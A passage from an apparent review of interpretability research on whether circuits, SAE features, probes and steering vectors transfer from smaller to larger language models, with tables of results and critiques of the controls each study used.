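| Llama-3 3B to 8B | 0.25 | 0.46 | 1.02 | 45% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B to 1.5B | 0.25 | 0.30 | 1.07 | 28% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B to 3B | 0.25 | 0.37 | 1.13 | 33% | 14% |
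| Qwen2.5 1.5B to 3B | 0.28 | 0.33 | 1.13 | 29% | 6% |

Even these figures overstate transfer, because "best" means the highest result from up to three ways of training W. In Qwen2.5, almost nothing transferred. Prediction was as poor from 1.5B to 3B as from 0.5B to 1.5B, and the jump to layer 0 that Venkatesh reports could help explain only the latter. Grouped-query attention can't explain the contrast with Llama, since both families use it.

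Shao and colleagues also tested whether the Llama gains came from a real correspondence between the models. Matching layers by relative depth scored 0.25 on every task from 1B to 3B, no better than an untrained W. Shuffling the columns of the trained W gave 0.25 to 0.30. Shuffling the small model's scores usually removed most of the gain, but one set of science questions still scored 0.40, compared with 0.47 for the intact method on an unseen task. In that case, W had apparently learned which parts of the larger model are useful for many tasks and needed little information from the small one.

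Two models can share much of a circuit even when the mapping predicts it poorly. Merullo and colleagues had already found the same main IOI steps in GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium, one of the few pairs known to share much of a circuit. Yet from small to medium, the predicted IOI circuit scored 0.22 even when W was trained on IOI, while direct attribution scored 1.42.

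## Carrying features and directions from small models to large ones

Shao and colleagues could predict almost nothing about a larger Qwen2.5 model's circuit from a smaller one's. Features and directions may be easier to transfer, because a researcher can translate whole activation vectors between two models without pairing their parts. To judge such a translation, we first need to know how much two models of the same size differ.

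### How alike are two copies of the same model?

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five versions of GPT-2 medium that differed only in their random seed. For each neuron in one version, they found the neuron in each of the others whose activations correlated with it most over 100 million tokens. Some high correlations would occur by chance among almost 100,000 candidates, so they repeated the search after randomly mixing the neurons within each layer and subtracted the result. Only 1.23% of neurons had an average correlation more than 0.5 above this baseline. The share was 4.16% in GPT-2 small but 1.26% in Pythia-160M, which is similar in size, so model size alone doesn't determine how many neurons recur. The neurons that recurred usually had a clear meaning. For example, some fired right after a comma and others fired in medical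 text.

SAE features recur more often, but the rate depends heavily on how researchers train the SAE. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Paulo and Belrose in which SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B with different random seeds shared only about 30% of their features. In their own experiment on Pythia-70M, Lim, Dasari and colleagues counted a feature as stable if two other training runs each contained a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. After a billion training tokens, 64% of features were stable when 64 were active per token, but only 3% were stable when 256 were active. All the runs saw their training text in the same order, which probably made matches more likely.

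The threshold does not explain these matches, because no pair of dictionaries produced a match above 0.7 when Lim and colleagues randomly rotated one of the two. In the SAEs with 64 or 128 active features, matched features also fired on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90.

Researchers can partly predict a feature's stability from a single SAE. Lim and colleagues fitted a classifier on Pythia-70M, using measures such as how close a feature is to its neighbours. It ranked the features of Pythia-410M almost as well as a classifier fitted on Pythia-410M itself (AUC of 0.819 against 0.831). On GPT-2 small, it did worse than chance (AUC of 0.414) until they rescaled the measures to suit that model, which raised the AUC to 0.772.

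SAE features that don't recur across training runs may still span a subspace that does. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2. The average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but most features reappeared either almost always or almost never. Those that almost never reappeared still spanned much the same subspace in each run, just as two different pairs of axes can describe the same plane. A claim about one of these features might therefore fail in a second SAE even though a claim about the subspace would hold.

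The subspace's effective dimension is about 60% of the residual stream's. A random subspace of that size would contain about 60% of an unrelated vector's squared length, so a high overlap is weaker evidence than it seems. Gerasimov and colleagues provide better evidence with a classifier trained to recognise unstable features by their direction in one run, which worked nearly as well on other runs. Removing unstable features did little harm to the model's predictions, although massive activations can make a few very influential features unstable too.

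Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) provide the most useful set of baselines in *Towards Universality*. For each SAE feature in Pythia-160M, they found the best-correlated feature in another SAE.

| Other SAE | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Same model, different SAE seed | 0.81 |
| Pythia-160M trained with a different seed | 0.76 |
| Mamba, a model with a different architecture | 0.74 |

Retraining the SAE on the same model already lowers the correlation from a perfect 1 to 0.81, so 0.81 is a fairer baseline than 1 for the 0.74 result. Changing the architecture lowered the score only slightly more than changing the model's seed did. The best matches were mostly simple features that fire on individual tokens. Features for more complex ideas usually matched less closely, so a good average is weaker evidence about them.

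### Why probes and steering vectors need different rules

Suppose that a researcher runs the same text through a small model A and a large model B and records an activation from each at every token. The researcher then fits an affine map from A to B, choosing the matrix M and constant b that make the squared error in

h(B) ≈ M h(A) + b

as small as possible. A second map goes the other way:

h(A) ≈ N h(B) + c

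The two models must split the text into the same tokens, or the researcher must align their tokens first.

A steering vector is a difference between activations, so the constant cancels:

(M h + b) − (M h′ + b) = M (h − h′)

The vector v in the small model therefore becomes Mv in the large one. A probe instead turns an activation into a score, w·h(A). To apply it to the large model, the researcher replaces h(A) with the reverse map:

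w·(N h(B) + c) = (Nᵀw)·h(B) + w·c

The probe's direction becomes Nᵀw, and its threshold has to allow for the extra constant w·c.

For example, suppose the small model's activation is (x, y) and the large model's is (4x + 1, y). The steering vector (1, 1) becomes (4, 1). The probe (1, 1), which gives the score x + y, becomes (¼, 1) with a constant of −¼. The last column shows the result of translating the probe by the steering rule.

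| Text | Small model | Original score | Large model | Correct probe | Probe (4, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (2, 3) | 5 | (9, 3) | 5 | 39 |
| Second | (3, 0) | 3 | (13, 0) | 3 | 52 |

The wrong rule reverses the order of the two texts. The opposite mistake, steering with (¼, 1), would change y sixteen times as much as x, although the original vector changed them equally. If the map is a pure rotation, both rules give the same vector, so one formula was enough for models quantized after rotation.

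Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested both rules on three models from different families, each with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They fitted the maps on neutral text, then transferred directions for truthfulness and sentiment between the models. Transferred probes kept 81 to 91% of the target probe's advantage over chance. Transferred steering vectors had 44 to 93% of the effect of the target model's own vectors, and did worse than the probes in 11 of the 12 combinations of concept and model pair. They report that each kind of direction transferred well only under its own rule.

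Part of this gap comes from the measure, because the target probes already scored close to perfect. On a measure without that ceiling, the probes kept 65 to 79% of the separation between the classes and did better than steering in 9 combinations. The maps also fitted texts about truthfulness and sentiment less well than neutral text, which may have weakened steering.

Even within one model, steering with the best truthfulness probe had only 21 to 64% of the effect of steering with a plain difference of averages, when both had the same side effect on other text. A probe that transfers between models is therefore weak evidence that steering will transfer too. The models were similar in size, so the experiment doesn't show whether the gap grows between small and large models.

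### Stitching a small model to a large one

In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) fitted maps between the activations of models in the same family, in both directions, with a penalty that encouraged the maps to undo each other. They then ran the first layers of one model, translated its activations, and ran the remaining layers of the other model on the result. The table gives the resulting prediction loss.

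| Small and large model | Small alone | Large alone | Starts small, ends large | Starts large, ends small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma-2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

Chen and colleagues describe these results as close to the original models' performance, which is fair for the GPT-2 pair but not for Gemma's small-to-large transfer. Given the small model's activations, GPT-2 medium predicted about as well as GPT-2 small. For Gemma, going from small to large gave a worse loss than either model alone, and a perplexity about 2.5 times that of the 9B model.

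The same maps can transfer a sparse autoencoder (SAE) from the small model to the large one. The researcher maps the large model's activation into the small model's space, applies the small model's SAE, and maps the reconstruction back. Because both maps are affine, these steps combine into a new SAE for the large model. Without further training, the new SAE reconstructed activations poorly. The fraction of variance unexplained rose from 0.17 to 0.52 for Pythia, from 0.11 to 0.39 for GPT-2, and from 0.21 to 0.42 for Gemma.

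The transferred SAE is a better starting point for training than random weights. On Pythia-160M, starting from it reduced the computation needed to explain about 90% of the variance by 30 to 50%, including the computation for the map. But training the small model's SAE takes about two-thirds as much computation as training the large model's, so this saves computation only for someone who already has the small SAE or wants both. Chen and colleagues also found faster training with GPT-2, but they did not train SAEs this way on Gemma.

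To see which features transfer, Chen and colleagues had a language model rewrite sentences, keeping their structure but changing their content. Structural features, such as one for the last comma in a list, fire on every version, while content features, such as those for food or animals, fire only on some. In the GPT-2 pair, structural features transferred fairly consistently, but content features tended to transfer either very well or badly. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models use much of their extra space for increasingly specific content.

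A transferred feature can also have new effects in the larger model. One feature in GPT-2 small switches off a later head by shifting its attention to the first token. In GPT-2 medium, the feature still does this to one head, but it also has the opposite effect on attention elsewhere, which Chen and colleagues could not explain.

### Steering Gemma 9B from a 2B model

Chen and colleagues also computed vectors that make Gemma-2-2B answer in another language and transferred them to Gemma-2-9B. On average over 20 languages, about 22% of answers were in the right language with the transferred vectors, compared with 32% with vectors computed in the 9B model. The results differed greatly between languages.

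| Language | 9B model's own vector | Vector from the 2B model |
|---|---|---|
| German | 85% | 83% |
| Spanish | 80% | 69% |
| Swedish | 79% | 31% |
| Greek | 87% | 4% |
| Czech | 55% | 0% |
| French | 9% | 69% |

Vectors for languages that are more common in web text generally transferred better. Greek is the clearest failure of transfer, because each model's own Greek vector worked at least 85% of the time. The French result reflects a bad baseline more than transfer, since the 9B model's own French vector hardly worked, although the 2B model's worked 83% of the time. Vectors for formatting instructions transferred less well than those for languages, perhaps because the maps had not been trained on the special tokens that mark turns in a chat.

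In *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) also steered Gemma-2-9B with vectors from the 2B model. They propose that an affine map connects the activations of any two models that share a tokenizer and training data. In one test, a transferred refusal vector changed the harmfulness of answers about as much as the 9B model's own vector, though each measurement averaged only 15 answers.

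In another test, they compared the two vectors on 13 sets of multiple-choice questions about topics such as self-awareness and political views. For each question, they recorded the gap between the logits of the two options under each vector, then correlated the two vectors' gaps across questions at each steering strength. The average correlation ranged from 0.73 to 0.98. But if neither vector had any effect, both would leave the model's original gaps unchanged and the correlation would be 1. A better test would correlate the changes that each vector caused.

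Bello and colleagues also add the map's constant to the steering vector, although the constant should cancel out. In the example above, (1, 1) would become (5, 1) and its opposite (−1, −1) would become (−3, −1). If the constant is large, every transferred vector points in much the same direction, whatever behaviour it came from. Sending random vectors through the same map would show whether this happens, but their steering tests don't include that control.

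### From 1.7 to 235 billion parameters

*VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) has the largest jump in model size. Vitenko looked for a direction that makes a reasoning model check its work less, and first trained a two-part tool on Qwen3-1.7B. One part describes an activation in words, and the other rebuilds the activation from that description.

At 35 points in one solution, the model was about to write a word expressing doubt, such as "Wait". Vitenko edited the tool's description of each point to say that the solution would continue instead. The second part of the tool then rebuilt one activation from each original description and one from its edited version. The steering vector was the average of the differences between these pairs, after each difference was scaled to the same length.

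Vitenko mapped this vector into three larger Qwen3 models and added it at paragraph breaks once the model had written 256 tokens. The table shows the results on 400 problems from MATH, a standard mathematics benchmark, and on 128 harder competition problems.

| Model | Tokens saved, MATH | Accuracy change, MATH | Accuracy change, competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 30.2% | −2.1 points | −7.0 points |
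| Qwen3-8B | 31.9% | −0.1 | −3.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30.2% | −0.6 | −5.4 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 35.1% | −0.8 | −5.6 |

The savings are similar partly because Vitenko tuned the steering strength of each larger model to match the small model's saving on practice questions. Such a strength existed at every size and reduced accuracy on MATH only slightly, which is better evidence for transfer. Random vectors sent through the same maps made the answers 3.5 to 7.2% longer, so the maps alone can't explain the effect.

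The mapped vector also saved more than a vector computed inside the larger model by taking the difference between its average activations before "Wait" and before ordinary paragraphs. That vector saved 26.7% on the 8B model and 25.9% on the 30B model. The 235B model also had 8-bit weights, so that transfer involved a change in both size and precision.

The direction doesn't distinguish useful checks from wasted ones, and accuracy fell on the competition problems at every size. The behaviour is also easy to influence without access to the model's activations. On the full GSM8K test, prompting Qwen3-1.7B to be concise cut token use by 34.9%, compared with 45.8% for the vector. All four models belong to one family, and the study covers only mathematics.

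### Could the map create the match?

An affine map has millions of adjustable numbers, so fitting one can produce an apparent relationship in data that contains none. A result from Bello and colleagues illustrates this risk. They fitted a linear map from the feature directions in an SAE for Gemma-2-9B to the 16,384 feature directions in an SAE for Gemma-2-2B. They measured an error of about 114 and call this strong evidence that the two feature spaces are related.

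If each direction has length 1, as is usual in SAEs, the reported fit is almost exactly what chance would produce. The total size of the first set is then √16,384 = 128, so an error of 114 leaves about 79% of the squared size unexplained. The map can combine 3,584 coordinates to fit 16,384 rows, so even with unrelated directions it would explain about 3,584/16,384, or 22%, of the squared size and leave an error of about 113.

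This is unsurprising, because the map paired feature 1 of one SAE with feature 1 of the other, and the numbering in separately trained SAEs is arbitrary. The random matrices that Bello and colleagues used for comparison gave much larger errors, possibly because the random entries were larger. Shuffling the order of the real features would have been a better control. The arbitrary numbering doesn't affect the steering experiments, where the maps pair activations from the same token.

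Training one dictionary on several models at once can also create agreement between them. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained a single dictionary for four models of about 1 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but feature 500, for example, is meant to have the same meaning in all four. The dictionary explained 96.6% as much variance as separate SAEs did.

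When active features are selected jointly for all the models, the joint selection itself produces some of the agreement between them. An earlier method, SPARC, had the highest correlations between models under joint selection. When features were selected separately for each model, SPARC no longer had the highest correlations, and the share of variance it explained in Gemma's activations fell from 63% to 25%. The dictionary from Ognev and colleagues explained about 82% in both cases. Under separate selection, its features also correlated across models 1.8 times as strongly as features that the researchers matched after training separate SAEs.

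This shows that one set of features can describe all four models with little loss. It doesn't show that the models developed the same features independently, because the dictionary was trained to rebuild one model's activations from another's features. Ognev and colleagues also attached new models without changing the dictionary, so the existing feature descriptions remained usable. They have not yet shown that this works between a small model and a much larger one.

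The strongest protection against a false match is to fit the map on one kind of text and test it on a behaviour not used in the fitting, as Sadeghi and Becker do. Vitenko adds another safeguard, random vectors, but fitted the maps on text that included reasoning traces, so the text was less separate from the behaviour.

These studies of size seem to lack two further controls. One is a map from an untrained network, or from simple word counts, to the large model. The small and large models read the same text, so some of the map's accuracy may reflect the words themselves. The other is a map between two models of the same size with different seeds, like the ones Wang and colleagues compared. Without it, we can't tell how much of the loss comes from the difference in size.

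### Features that only the larger model has

Gemma-2-2B's residual stream has 2,304 coordinates and Gemma-2-9B's has 3,584. A linear map from the first to the second can reach at most 2,304 independent directions, so it misses at least 1,280. An SAE transferred from the small model can't detect a feature that lies entirely in those missed directions, however well the map fits on average.

Chen and colleagues found signs that the larger Gemma model uses information that their maps can't carry through the smaller one's activation space. When they translated the small model's activations into the large model's space and back, the small model's loss rose by less than 1%. When they translated the large model's activations into the small model's space and back, the large model's loss rose from 2.36 to 2.66, which raises perplexity by about 35%.

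Global similarity scores can also mislead by overstating how much models converge. Gröger and others (2026), cited by Lim and colleagues, found that much of the apparent convergence on such scores disappears after calibration, but agreement about which inputs are close neighbours remains.

Vitenko's explanation tool tests more directly what the small model misses. Its descriptions recovered 0.632 of the variance in the 1.7B model's own activations. To use the tool on a larger model, Vitenko mapped the larger model's activation down to the 1.7B model, had the tool describe and rebuild it, and mapped the result back up. The table gives the share of the larger model's variance recovered by this route and three others.

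| Starting point and route | 8B | 30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Larger model's activation, with description | 0.334 | 0.386 |
| 1.7B model's activation on the same text, with description | 0.318 | 0.374 |
| Larger model's activation, maps only | 0.584 | 0.686 |
| Larger model's activation, with descriptions shuffled between texts | −0.612 | −0.613 |

Shuffled descriptions scored negative, so the descriptions do contain information about their own text. But starting from the small model's activation worked almost as well as starting from the larger model's, so most of that information was available without looking at the larger model. Vitenko attributes most of the loss to the step through words, although the maps alone lose 0.416 of the variance in the 8B model and 0.314 in the 30B model, at least half of the total loss in each case.

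Vitenko also compared each larger model with the 1.7B model at about 960 points where both had read the same text. If the descriptions captured what was specific to the larger model, they should have differed most where the two models differed most in their chance of expressing doubt next. The correlation between these differences was only 0.09 to 0.19 for the 8B model and 0.07 to 0.12 for the 30B model. Reading the steering direction directly from the mapped activations gave correlations of 0.38 and 0.17, so the descriptions had lost some of the signal specific to the larger model. Someone who used the tool to monitor the larger model would mainly learn how the small one interprets the same text.

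A researcher could look for features that only the larger model has by subtracting the map's prediction from each of the larger model's activations and training an SAE on the remainder. Some of the remainder would be noise or chance differences between training runs, so the researcher would also need to run the same analysis on two models of equal size for comparison. Ablating the features that appear only in the larger model would then show whether it relies on them.
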